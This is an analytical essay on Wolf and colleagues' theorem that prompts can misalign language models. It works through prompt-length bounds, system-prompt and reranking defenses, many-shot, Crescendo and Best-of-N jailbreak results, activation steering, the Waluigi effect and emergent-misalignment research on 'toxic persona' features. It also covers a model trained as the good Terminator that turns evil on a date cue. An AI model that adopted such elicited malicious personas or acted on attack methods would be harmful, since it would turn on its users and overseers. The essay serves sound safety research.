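| Sentences in the prompt | Straight line (nats) | True mixture with the same α and β (nats) |
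|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 60 | 30 |

By Hutter's bound, the divergences of a component from its mixture add up to at most log 1/α on average, which is 30 for a component with a weight of e⁻³⁰. The divergences on the straight line add up to 60, so no component with that weight could have produced them. A component that behaved exactly like the stand-in would need a log 1/α of at least 60.

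The starting height equals log 1/α only when P− and P+ never produce the same sentence, a condition Wolf and colleagues state. But a single sentence from P− would then show which component produced it, and the curve would drop to zero after that sentence.

The range of 18 to 30 nats is therefore a poor estimate of the prior weight. It mostly reflects how far fine-tuning moved the stand-in away from the chat model. A fine-tuned model will differ from the original whether or not the original contains it as a component. The error matters less for prompt length, since doubling log 1/α at most doubles the length in Theorem 1.

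The slope has a similar weakness. If two curves reach zero after the same number of sentences, the one that starts five times higher also falls five times faster. The pretrained model was not trained to avoid the stand-in's behavior, so it probably starts closer to the stand-in, and this alone would give it a smaller slope. The fivefold gap therefore only weakly supports the conjecture that RLHF raises β.

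The agreement between the predicted and observed lengths is also weaker evidence for a mixture than it looks, because once the chat model gives nearly the same probabilities as the stand-in, it has to behave like the stand-in, whatever made the probabilities similar. The experiment does show that a few sentences from the stand-in are enough to make them similar. A mixture could explain this, but so could a general tendency to continue a text in the way it began.

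### The prompts that worked contained turn markers

The stand-in in the second experiment was trained on statements separated by turn markers, and the prompts it generated also contained these markers. Such a prompt has the format of a conversation already in progress, with some of the bad statements placed where the chat model's own earlier answers would be.

The line-break prompts in the first experiment did not misalign the chat model. Wolf and colleagues chose that format because they needed a P+ that would stay well-behaved. Whether bad statements about the same behavior misaligned the model therefore depended on the format.

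This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of the theorem. If the line-break stand-in were a component of the chat model, its text should have shifted the model's weight toward that component. At more than 20 nats per sentence, two sentences would contribute more than 40 nats, which exceeds the largest reported value of log 1/α. Either the stand-in corresponds to no component, or the component is far rarer than estimated.

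These results do not contradict the theorem, because it allows components to have different weights, and a component that produces bad text in the form of a conversation may have a much larger weight in the chat model. But the number of bad sentences in a prompt did not determine the outcome by itself. A service that removed turn markers from its users' messages might have blocked these prompts.

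The behaviors were also mild. Wolf and colleagues report the prompting experiments for agreeableness and opposition to immigration, so a bad answer was a nasty remark or a hostile opinion. A post-trained model may resist requests for dangerous help much more strongly, and complying with them can require knowledge that a rude remark does not. We can't assume that α or β would be similar for those requests.

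### Clusters are not components

Wolf and colleagues also looked for signs of a mixture inside the model. They trained a classifier to tell good statements from bad ones using the vector that represents a statement's last token in first-generation LLaMA models. Its accuracy averaged just over 95 percent across 100 behaviors for both the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models. Good and bad statements therefore occupy different regions of the model's internal space.

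To get from these clusters to a mixture, they write a vector r as the sum of a bad part r− and a remainder r+. The model's last layer multiplies r by a matrix U to give every token a score, so Ur = Ur− + Ur+. But the softmax that follows exponentiates the scores, which turns the sum into a product. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and each part alone would give the first one a probability of 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. Together they give it odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent, whereas any mixture of two distributions that each give it 80 percent would also give it 80 percent.

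Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that softmax is not linear. They expand the exponential as a power series and assign to P− the terms that involve only r−. These terms add up to (eˣ − 1)/Z, where x is the score that r− gives a token and Z is the constant that normalizes the probabilities. This sum is negative whenever x is negative, so in general the result is not a probability distribution.

Even a valid split would apply only to the next token after one particular text, but the theorem requires a split of whole texts. LLaMA would also need to represent the difference between kind and unkind statements to predict text well, whether or not it is a mixture.

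### From existence to finding a prompt

In their slides, Wolf and colleagues call the misaligning prompt "tractable by construction", but the construction in the proof needs the true P−. In the experiment, they instead sampled texts from a stand-in for P−, and on average these texts misaligned the chat model, which shows that someone can find such prompts in practice. This is probably their most useful empirical result, and it holds even if the chat model is not a mixture.

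The method needs only a few hundred bad statements and a model to fine-tune. However, the stand-ins came from the same model family as the target, so it is unclear how well the prompts would work on an unrelated model. Wolf and colleagues also report no comparison with bad statements pasted directly from the dataset. Pasting those statements may work just as well, in which case the construction in the proof would explain little of the prompts' success.

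### Later estimates

No one appears to have repeated these measurements on a newer model. The closest later work is *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, whose main experiments use five personas from the same collection of statements. It needs no stand-in because it asks a model whether it would say a given statement. The prompt contains up to 128 such questions, each with the answer the persona would give, and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on a new question show how far the model has adopted the persona.

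Without steering, the fitted formula for the log odds of the persona after N examples is

b + cN^(1−η),

where b is the log prior odds, c measures the strength of the evidence and η is the decay exponent. Predictions from the full formula, which also includes activation steering, had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B gave similar results. The larger Llama 3.1 70B adopted personas after only a few examples, sooner than the smaller models. These correlations come from holding out some strengths of steering, not from predicting longer prompts, so they don't test whether evidence keeps accumulating beyond the lengths used in the fit.

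Because this approach estimates prior odds and evidence from the model's own answers, it is a better guide to α and β than the distance to a fine-tuned copy. But every model in the study was already post-trained, so the results cannot confirm the fivefold difference that Wolf and colleagues found. The before-and-after curves that Arora and colleagues fitted cannot confirm it either, although their three personality tests come from the same collection.

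## System prompts, conversations and reranking

In Theorem 1 the attacker writes the whole prompt and the model gives one answer. Real services have three features that can help the defender. A developer usually puts a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, before anything the user writes. In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the text it reads next. A service can also sample several answers and return only the best one. Wolf and colleagues proved a theorem for each case. In all three, the attacker has to write more but can still misalign the model, although the theorem about sampling several answers needs a stronger assumption than they state.

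### An aligning prefix

In the two-author machine, a civil sentence provides 1.53 nats of evidence for the polite author, and an insult provides 2.30 nats for the rude one. If a developer starts every text with ten civil sentences, this lowers the log-odds of the rude author by a further 15.3 nats. An attacker then needs ten insults instead of three to pass even odds.

Theorem 2 generalizes this to a prefix s₀ of |s₀| sentences written by P+. The proof first limits how much evidence the prefix can carry. P+ is β′-undistinguishable from P− if each sentence that P+ writes gives, on average, less than β′ nats of evidence for P+ over P−. A particular prefix may carry more than the average, so the proof also needs σ-similarity. This is the limit on variance from Theorem 5 (nσ² over n sentences), now applied to text from P+ and required after any earlier text. With probability at least 1−δ, the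 prefix then carries no more than

β′|s₀| + σ√(|s₀|/δ) nats.

The attacker has to continue from a passage that P− would hardly ever write. Definition 2 does not cover such passages, so Wolf and colleagues assume prompt-distinguishability, a version of that condition for texts that end with a bad sentence. The attacker must write a bad sentence as a trigger. The final assumption, positivity, is that P+ is less likely than P− to write any given bad sentence, whatever the earlier text, so the trigger does not make the attacker's task harder.

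Positivity is a stronger assumption than this proof needs. A vicious component might be less likely than a courteous one to write a mild complaint, which would violate positivity. But the attacker chooses the trigger, so the proof needs only one bad sentence that P− is more likely than P+ to write. If there were no such sentence, P+ would misbehave at least as often as P− after the same prefix.

Under these assumptions, the prompt length that is always enough is

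(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) + (β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1.

The published theorem has log 1/δ in place of log 1/ε. This appears to be a misprint, since the proof uses log 1/ε and, with log 1/δ, the length would not depend on how close to γ the attacker wants to get.

With log 1/α = 20, β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ² = 50, which are close to the values reported for Llama 2, and δ = ε = 0.1, the four terms for a ten-sentence prefix are 1.2, 15, 3.5 and 1. They add up to 20.7, so 21 sentences from the attacker are enough, compared with two when there is no prefix. For long prefixes, each additional prefix sentence adds about β′/β, or 1.5, sentences to the attacker's prompt.

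Developers write real system prompts rather than sampling them at random from P+, so they can choose sentences that carry unusually strong evidence, just as attackers can. A prefix that carries E nats of evidence for P+ adds E/β sentences to the attacker's bound. In the theory, an instruction to behave well can work only as evidence about which component is generating the text, because a persistent P− produces bad behavior regardless of instructions.

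Llama 2's safety prompt delayed the attack's success by one sentence. If the model were a mixture, this would mean that the whole safety prompt carried only about as much evidence as one of the attacker's sentences.

### Conversations

Suppose a user of the two-author machine writes one insult at a time, and the machine answers each with a civil sentence. Each reply cancels about two-thirds of an insult, so bringing the rude author to even odds takes seven insults instead of three. If the machine answers with two civil sentences, each exchange lowers the rude author's odds. An attacker who keeps writing single insults then makes no progress until the machine happens to reply rudely.

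Theorem 3 covers this case. It uses the assumptions of Theorem 2 and also requires the β′ limit to hold after any text that ends with a bad sentence. For n replies a₁ to aₙ, the total amount of text that the user needs is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) + Σ[(β′/β)|aᵢ| + (σ/β)√(n|aᵢ|/δ)] + n.

The sum counts the sentences needed to offset the evidence in the model's replies, and the final n adds one trigger sentence per message. With the same values as before and five replies of two sentences each, the total is 39 sentences, in messages of at most eight sentences. This is nearly twice the length needed against a ten-sentence prefix, mostly because the proof allows for unfavorable random variation in each reply separately. Pooling the variation over all ten sentences would reduce the total to about 25.

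The bound is also pessimistic for the attacker because it assumes every reply comes from P+. Once P− has most of the weight, the replies usually come from P− and help the attacker.

Real conversations can be easier to exploit than single long prompts. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions. A prompt with 32 examples of harmful compliance succeeded against GPT-4o 10.1 percent of the time, while Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, succeeded every time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 10.2 and 88.9 percent.

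This doesn't contradict Theorem 3, which gives only an upper bound on the text required. But the intuition behind the theorem is that an aligned model will resist. In a gradual attack, the early requests may be mild enough for the model to answer, and its cooperative replies then do little to protect it.

### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-n reranking, a service samples n answers and returns the one with the highest behavior score. Suppose that P− gives only bad answers and P+ only good ones. The service then returns a bad answer only if all n come from P−, which has probability wⁿ, where w is the weight of P− after the prompt. When w is close to one, 1 − wⁿ is about n(1−w). The attacker must therefore make the remaining weight of P+ about n times smaller, which takes another log n nats. The length in Theorem 4 is

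(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4 + log n).

At β = 2, a thousand samples add about 3.5 sentences to the guaranteed length. For α = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1, that length rises from nine sentences to thirteen, while the service does a thousand times as much work for each answer.

The proof assumes the reranker always recognizes a good answer. Real rerankers make mistakes, but these only help the attacker, so the guarantee still holds. More seriously, the proof ignores good answers from P−. Theorem 1 requires only that the average score of P− never exceed γ, so P− may sometimes give good answers.

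The reranked two-author machine is a counterexample to Theorem 4 as stated. Even if a prompt gives the rude author all the weight, one answer in five is civil, so at least one of ten answers is civil 89 percent of the time. With reranking, the machine therefore returns an insult in only 10.7 percent of cases. Its average score is +0.79, far above the γ of −0.6 that the theorem guarantees.

A weaker version of the theorem does hold. A prompt of the same length brings the reranked model to within ε of the score that P− would get with reranking, because n answers from the model differ in distribution from n answers from P− by at most n(1−w). Under this version, reranking still gives the defender little protection if P− almost never behaves well. For example, a component that misbehaves 99.99 percent of the time has about a 90 percent chance of giving a thousand bad answers in a row.

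One defense that Chen and colleagues tested generates five candidate answers and ranks them. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the success rate of the attack with 32 harmful examples from 63.5 to 52.0 percent on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. If each candidate had independently been harmful 63.5 percent of the time and the ranking had been perfect, the rate would have fallen to about 10 percent. Either the ranking missed harmless answers, or the model answered some requests harmfully almost every time.

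Attackers can use repeated sampling too, as in Best-of-N jailbreaking, where a single harmful answer out of many is enough.

### Safe examples in the prompt

If bad text is evidence for P−, good text should be evidence for P+, and the prior odds favor the defender. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested both effects in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. Their in-context attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance with harmful requests, while their in-context defense uses examples of refusals.

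They analyzed both with the same two-component mixture. They assumed that an answer depends only on the current request once the component is fixed, and that every example carries more than Δ nats. The number of harmful examples that is enough is then

(1/Δ)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 2).

The formula for safe examples uses log 1/(1−α) instead of log 1/α. With α = 10⁻⁶, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give nine harmful examples and two safe ones. Wei and colleagues connect this difference to their finding that one or two safe examples gave useful protection.

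The comparison is misleading, however, because the second formula assumes that no one is attacking. A model with such a small α behaves almost exactly like P+ and needs no safe examples. Against an attack, each safe example cancels about one harmful example. If every example carries exactly two nats, nine harmful examples give P− 98.5 percent of the weight. Adding two safe examples reduces this to about 55 percent, and adding four reduces it to about 2 percent.

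Wei and colleagues also tested the two methods against each other on Vicuna-7B, an open model, with the safe examples placed first. The table gives the attack's success rate.

| Harmful examples | No safe examples | One safe example | Two safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 45% | 38% | 36% |
| 10 | 87% | 59% | 56% |

Safe examples lower the odds of success, as the mixture predicts, but the second has much less effect than the first. Against ten harmful examples, the first lowers the log-odds by about 1.5 and the second by only 0.1. Under the mixture, equally strong pieces of evidence should lower them equally. This is a rough test, because a success rate is an average over many requests, not a posterior weight.

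The defense was also weaker against attackers who could adapt to it. Two safe examples cut the success rate on Vicuna from 60 to 4 percent when the attacker added text that an algorithm had optimized on other models. When the algorithm optimized the text against Vicuna with the safe examples in place, the attack succeeded 75 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent without the defense.

Later work suggests that the content and position of the examples matter as much as their number. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that retrieves safe examples suited to the type of attack. Four such examples brought the average attack success rate below 10 percent on three open models. This is compatible with a mixture, since a refusal that closely matches the attack could be stronger evidence than a generic one.

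The effect of a refused request's position is harder to reconcile with the theory. Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by placing a single refused request at different points in a prompt with 32 harmful examples. The attack succeeded 58.0 percent of the time when the refused request came first, 42.5 percent when it was in the middle, and 4.2 percent when it came after the attacker's final request. Without this defense, the attack succeeded 63.5 percent of the time, although the paper is inconsistent about whether that figure is for 32 or 64 harmful examples.

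Under Wei and colleagues' assumptions, the order of the evidence makes no difference, because the total is the same. A model that discounts older evidence would fit the results better. The final position may also work for the simpler reason that the model has just read a refusal when it begins its answer. The added example barely affected performance on ordinary tasks, with accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems falling from 78.1 to 77.8 percent.

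Adding examples of safe answers to a system prompt can make a model less safe. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added three example refusals to a role prompt, which described the model as a safe assistant, and to a task prompt, which described its task as giving safe answers. Across four ordinary models under six jailbreak methods on AdvBench, the refusals raised the share of safe answers by an average of 2.2 percentage points with the role prompt but lowered it by 6.9 points with the task prompt. For a Qwen model in reasoning mode, the share fell by 13.2 points with the role prompt and 15.9 points with the task prompt.

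When results were averaged over all the test sets, the benefit for role prompts disappeared. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to Bayesian updating and the losses to examples that distract the model from its instructions. If refusals counted only as evidence for good behavior, there should have been no losses.

### Steering the model from inside

All of these defenses leave the model's internal workings unchanged. In a follow-up paper, *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) studied activation steering, which adds vectors to a model's hidden layers. Developers typically find these vectors by comparing the model's activity on good and bad text.

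The main assumption is that good and bad answers occupy regions of the last layer that a flat boundary can separate, and that steering pushes the model toward the good side. Let r be the strength of steering, B₀ the behavior expectation without it, and m a constant that depends on the model and the vectors. If every answer scores either −1 or +1, the steered behavior expectation is at least

tanh(mr + artanh B₀).

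The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises toward +1, and artanh is its inverse. With only two possible scores, artanh B₀ is half the log-odds of a good answer, so steering adds at least 2mr nats to those log-odds. If a prompt makes the model misbehave 99 percent of the time and m = 1, a steering strength of r = 4.6 is enough to make it behave well 99 percent of the time.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that strong enough steering can produce a good answer after any attack, but the required strength depends on the attack. With m = 1, a fixed strength of 2.5 guarantees only five nats. If P− always misbehaves, an attacker can use up that guarantee with two or three more sentences at β = 2. A model with the same vectors added at every step is another frozen model, so Theorem 1 applies to it if it still contains a persistent, distinguishable component. The developer would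 have to adjust the strength to the prompt to avoid the theorem in general.

A fixed steering strength can be enough if P− sometimes produces good behavior. In the two-author machine, no prompt pushes the average score below −0.6. If steering met the assumptions in that example, mr = 1.5 would keep the average score above +0.66 after every prompt.

Steering also has a cost, because it disturbs answers to unrelated questions. Wolf and colleagues model this disturbance as random noise in the scores of the likeliest answers. If P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, they show that with high probability the steered model's probability is at most

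P₀ / [P₀ + (1−P₀)·a·(1 + c²r²/2)],

where a and c are constants that depend on the question and the model. The cost therefore grows with the square of the strength when r is small, while the gain in behavior is roughly linear unless B₀ is close to −1. Halving a small r halves the gain but cuts the cost to a quarter, so light steering is the most efficient.

For P₀ = 0.9 and a = c = 0.5, the upper bound is 0.91 at a strength of r = 2.5, 0.83 at 4.6 and 0.57 at 10. The bound starts above P₀, so it proves a drop below P₀ only once r exceeds about 2.8.

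In experiments on Llama 2 13B, with and without post-training, a steering strength r of 2.5 was enough to move the behavior expectation from negative to positive in the direction of steering. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only moderately at that strength, and the declines in both this accuracy and coding performance grew roughly with the square of r. The behavior tests used harmful instructions and racist statements as prompts, not the long misaligning prompts of Theorem 1, so they did not test how much steering such a prompt would require.

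## Personas and the Waluigi effect

The theorem's mixture builds on an earlier, informal idea that a language model holds many characters and a prompt brings one of them forward. Wolf and colleagues cite two versions, a 2022 paper on how models infer who wrote a text and a 2023 essay by Cleo Nardo on the "Waluigi effect". The essay goes further than the theorem. Nardo claimed that training a model toward a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out, and that conversations tend to fall into the opposite character and stay there.

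### Authors and characters

Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model has to infer what kind of person is writing to predict text well. The paper illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. A third of the authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both. The distribution over whole articles is therefore exactly a mixture of three distributions, one for each type of author.

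Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without telling it who wrote which. A simple classifier could then identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for one type of author, the network wrote that type's statements 89 percent of the time.

This shows that a network can learn a mixture when its training text is a mixture, but real text may not be one. Andreas also describes an earlier model, trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which the value of a single neuron predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a review was favorable. Changing that value changed the tone of the reviews the model wrote. Because the value can rise and fall, it seems more like a range of attitudes than two kinds of reviewer.

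Also in 2022, an AI researcher writing as janus proposed thinking of language models as simulators. On this view, the model resembles the laws of physics, and the characters in its text resemble objects that obey those laws. A character can have goals that the model lacks, and the same model can also write that character's enemy. Several characters can share a scene and all disappear when it changes.

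That last point complicates the link with the theorem. The theorem's components generate whole texts, so the closest equivalent would be an author or a type of document, not a villain in a novel. A novel with a villain also contains many harmless sentences.

Nardo wrote the simulator idea as a formula in which every process that might be generating the text has a prior weight, and the prompt changes those weights. With only two processes, this is the reweighted mixture in the proof of Theorem 1, though Nardo described the updating as only roughly Bayesian. In the discussion that followed, Nardo conceded that a model can be split into processes in more than one way, which threatens to make the theory arbitrary or trivial. Wolf and colleagues avoid that problem by requiring a component that is persistent and distinguishable.

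### Where the name comes from

In Nintendo's video games, Waluigi is the scheming counterpart of Luigi, Mario's brother. Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect* traces the phrase to a Twitter post of 20 February 2023 about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was then in the news for its hostile replies. Nardo's essay followed on 2 March.

Nardo's example is a chatbot whose prompt describes it as hating croissants. Someone who read that description in a story might believe it, or might suspect that the character secretly loves croissants but lives under a tyranny that forbids them. Nardo called the sincere character a luigi and the pretender a waluigi, and argued that the model would assign some probability to each.

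### Does training bring the opposite closer?

Nardo offered three reasons to think so. Rules tend to appear near violations of them, so a forum that bans a topic probably has members who keep raising it. Stories often pair a hero with a villain who has the opposite traits. Finally, it takes a lot of information to specify a detailed character, but very little to reverse one of its traits afterwards.

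The third reason is easy to express in a mixture. Suppose that before training, a polite and knowledgeable assistant has a weight of one in 10,000, and its treacherous double, which behaves identically until some cue arrives, has a weight of one in a million. Other characters make up the rest, and a tenth of them are ill-behaved. The assistant and its double both give the answers that training rewards, so training multiplies the odds of each against the other characters by a million.

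| Character | Weight before training | Weight after training |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.01% | 98.0% |
| Treacherous double | 0.0001% | 0.98% |
| Other ill-behaved characters | 10.0% | 0.10% |
| All ill-behaved characters | 10.0% | 1.08% |

In this example, training makes the assistant's double almost ten thousand times more likely, which is consistent with Nardo's argument. But it also reduces the total weight of ill-behaved characters by about nine-tenths, so bad behavior becomes rarer overall.

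The double is not persistent, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it, although an attacker who knows the cue may still elicit it easily. A character that never pretended could satisfy the theorem's condition, but it would also give bad answers during training, so training would reduce its weight.

If "easier" means needing a shorter prompt, β would also have to rise enough to outweigh the fall in α. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF raises β, but the theorem does not prove it.

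Their own experiments count against the broad version of the claim, since the pretrained Llama 2 model began misbehaving sooner under bad prompts than the chat model did. One participant in the original discussion objected that Nardo's claim rested largely on Bing's chatbot, which might have been badly trained, and that ChatGPT's training seemed to have made it harder to manipulate. A reply essay, *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, argued that training toward a trait should not make its opposite easier to elicit if the trait is simple and both are already common in the training text.

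A narrower version has better support. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) presents evidence that training teaches a model what kind of character its assistant is. In one experiment it describes, researchers trained a model to answer like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, it behaved like the evil Terminator instead.

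The two Terminators share almost every trait except their purpose, so a small cue is enough to reverse it. The model might represent two characters and use the date to infer which one is speaking, or it might have learned a single character whose behavior depends on the year. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and neither requires the evil Terminator to be persistent.

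### Does the bad character take over by itself?

Nardo's other claim was that waluigis are attractors. Nardo based this on an asymmetry: "Polite people are always polite; rude people are sometimes rude and sometimes polite." A polite reply is compatible with both characters, but a rude one rules out the luigi. Nardo reasoned that in a long enough conversation the model will eventually be rude, leaving only the waluigi from then on.

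In an exact mixture, this does not follow. Let w be the posterior weight of P− after a text s, and let the model itself write the next sentence s′. By Bayes' rule, the new weight is

w′ = w·P−(s′ | s) / P(s′ | s).

To find the average new weight, multiply each possible value by the probability P(s′ | s) that the model writes that sentence, and add up the results. P(s′ | s) cancels:

E[w′] = Σ P(s′ | s) · w·P−(s′ | s)/P(s′ | s) = w·Σ P−(s′ | s) = w.

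The last step holds because the probabilities that P− gives to all possible next sentences add up to one. For any two components, the weight of P− is therefore a martingale, meaning that it stays the same on average when the model continues its own text.

The asymmetry remains, but the frequencies offset it. Suppose the waluigi starts with a weight of 1 percent and is polite half the time, while the luigi is always polite.

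| Sentences the model has written | Chance that one of them was rude | Weight of the waluigi if none was | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.50% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.97% | 0.03% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.999% | 0.001% | 1% |

One rude sentence raises the waluigi's weight to 100 percent, while a polite one only halves its odds. But polite sentences are far more common, and each makes a later rude sentence less likely. The chance that the model is ever rude is at most 1 percent, the waluigi's starting weight. A participant in the original discussion made the same point with a similar example, and another noted that Nardo's conclusion would follow only if the luigi had zero prior weight.

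Ville's inequality extends this to every mixture. Suppose P− starts with weight w₀, and let p be the chance that its weight ever reaches some level c. Stop the text as soon as the weight reaches c, or after n sentences if it has not. The average weight when the text stops is still w₀. The texts that reached c contribute at least c each and the others contribute at least zero, so c times the chance of reaching c within n sentences is at most w₀. This is true for every n, and therefore

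p ≤ w₀/c.

Without a prompt, a component with a weight of 1 percent thus has at most a 2 percent chance of ever reaching a weight of 50 percent. For a component with a weight of one in a million, the chance is at most two in a million. These limits don't apply when there is a prompt, because the model did not write it and an attacker can choose sentences the model would hardly ever produce.

### Ways a model could drift

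The derivation assumes that the model remembers the whole text, samples from its exact distribution and follows one component throughout. If any of these assumptions is false, the average weight can change.

A participant in the original discussion gave an example in which the two characters start at even odds and the context window holds ten sentences. The luigi is always polite. The waluigi is polite half the time until its first rude sentence, and always rude afterwards. After ten polite sentences, the waluigi's weight is 1/1025, and it cannot fall further because older sentences drop out of the window. Each new sentence then has about one chance in 2,050 of being rude. Eventually one will be, and every sentence after it will be rude too.

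Nardo accepted the correction, writing that transitions to the waluigi are not inevitable and that a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever. The example also depends heavily on the size of the window. With room for a hundred sentences, the chance of a rude one would fall to about 4 × 10⁻³¹ per sentence.

Many services sharpen a model's distribution when they sample from it, which makes likely sentences likelier and favors whichever character is more predictable. If a luigi that is always polite and a waluigi that is polite half the time have equal weight, the next sentence is polite with probability 75 percent. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities raises this to 90 percent and lowers the waluigi's average weight after one sentence from 50 to 40 percent. If the waluigi always behaved the same way and the luigi varied, the same calculation would raise the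 waluigi's average weight to 60 percent.

A model whose characters switch can also drift toward the bad one. In the earlier example, the bad character's share settles at about 2 percent, even if it starts at one in a million.

### Can a conversation come back?

Nardo pointed to published conversations in which Bing's chatbot turned rude and never became friendly again. Others in the discussion doubted that this happens in general. One had used a jailbreak to get a single harmful answer from ChatGPT, which then went back to behaving well and refused the next requests. Nardo's side could answer that the refusals might come from a waluigi that was pretending again. This can't be ruled out, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because both good and bad behavior would then count as signs of a waluigi.

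Another objection was that good characters sometimes pretend to be bad. Fiction has many gruff heroes and undercover agents, so a luigi has a small probability of saying something rude. A rude sentence is then only finite evidence of a bad character, and enough good behavior can outweigh it. Nardo agreed that such double agents have some weight but guessed that it was small. Nardo also argued that they would not make the model safe, since a double agent will still give harmful information to keep up the act.

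The most practical suggestion was to train models on conversations in which an assistant behaves badly and then corrects itself. This could make recovery a normal part of the assistant's behavior. Unlike making bad behavior rarer, it would directly counter the tendency of bad behavior to persist once it starts.

A limited part of the attractor claim still holds, and an attacker can use it. If the good character almost never writes a certain kind of sentence, one example of it in the prompt may be decisive, but no single polite sentence can help the defender as much.

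### Features that resemble characters

Nardo and janus argued mostly from stories and chatbots' behavior. Since 2025, researchers have looked for characters inside the models. Many were studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly elsewhere. In the first experiment to show this, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

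In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They compared 2.1 million features before and after training and picked out the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

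The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Increasing its activation made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. How much its activation rose during training also distinguished every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

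The feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad. Misbehavior did not appear in the tests until the share reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. This resembles the two-author machine, where the first insult multiplies the rude author's odds by ten but hardly changes what the machine writes. However, a feature's activity is not a posterior weight, and the evidence here came from training instead of a prompt.

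The results seem to reflect several bad tendencies that can combine in varying amounts, rather than a single ill-behaved component. Seven of the other nine features involved sarcasm, satire or fiction. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features led to them. Models trained on different bad data also misbehaved in different patterns, none of which matched any one feature.

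Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training. If training for good behavior made the opposite behavior easier to elicit, the safety-trained model should have become misaligned more easily. With supervised fine-tuning, the two versions did not differ meaningfully. In reinforcement learning experiments on another model, o3-mini, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the safety-trained one. These experiments changed the models' weights, so they are only indirect evidence about prompts.

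Misalignment of this kind was also easy to reverse. After 35 small training steps on secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o's score fell to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice, an unrelated subject, lowered it to 0.5 percent. Nardo's attractor claim is about conversations, not training, but a bad character doesn't seem especially stable if a little good training can remove it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked where such features come from. In four open models, changing a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 percent, and the reverse change returned misaligned models almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to these features and found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful agency.

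This fits Nardo's suggestion that models learn bad characters from fiction, and gives some support to Wolf and colleagues' appeal to the sources of the training text. It does not show that any source became a separate component. Participants in the original discussion asked whether removing fiction from the training text would solve the problem. Answering that would require training a model on the remaining text, because tracing features to documents is not enough.

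### Training as evidence about a character

Among recent accounts, the persona selection model is the most similar to the theorem's mixture. According to Marks and colleagues, a model first learns to simulate many characters, and post-training then selects and refines one, the Assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* formalizes this by treating the pretrained model as a distribution over personas and each training example as evidence about the Assistant. Each example raises the weight of personas that would have given the same answer and lowers the weight of the others. After training, there is still a distribution over personas, which the text of a conversation can shift further.

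This would explain emergent misalignment. A person who plants security flaws in someone else's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code raises the weight of malicious personas. The same reasoning would explain why the effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. A helpful programmer and a malicious one would both comply with that request, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the example provides almost no evidence about which persona wrote the code.

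Marks and colleagues synthesize other people's experiments and do not estimate any weights. They are also unsure how completely the Assistant's character explains a model's behavior. *The Persona Selection Model* explicitly allows the Assistant to differ from one context to the next, so it supports the idea that text acts as evidence, but not persistence. *A Case for Model Persona Research* assumes even less, because it defines a persona loosely as a set of tendencies that go together in the training text. This leaves open whether anything generates a whole text from start to finish.

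### Traits that come in degrees

Persona vectors give a more continuous picture of personality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as steering vectors for personality traits. Each is a direction in the space of the model's internal activity, and shifting the activity along that direction strengthens or weakens a trait by degrees.

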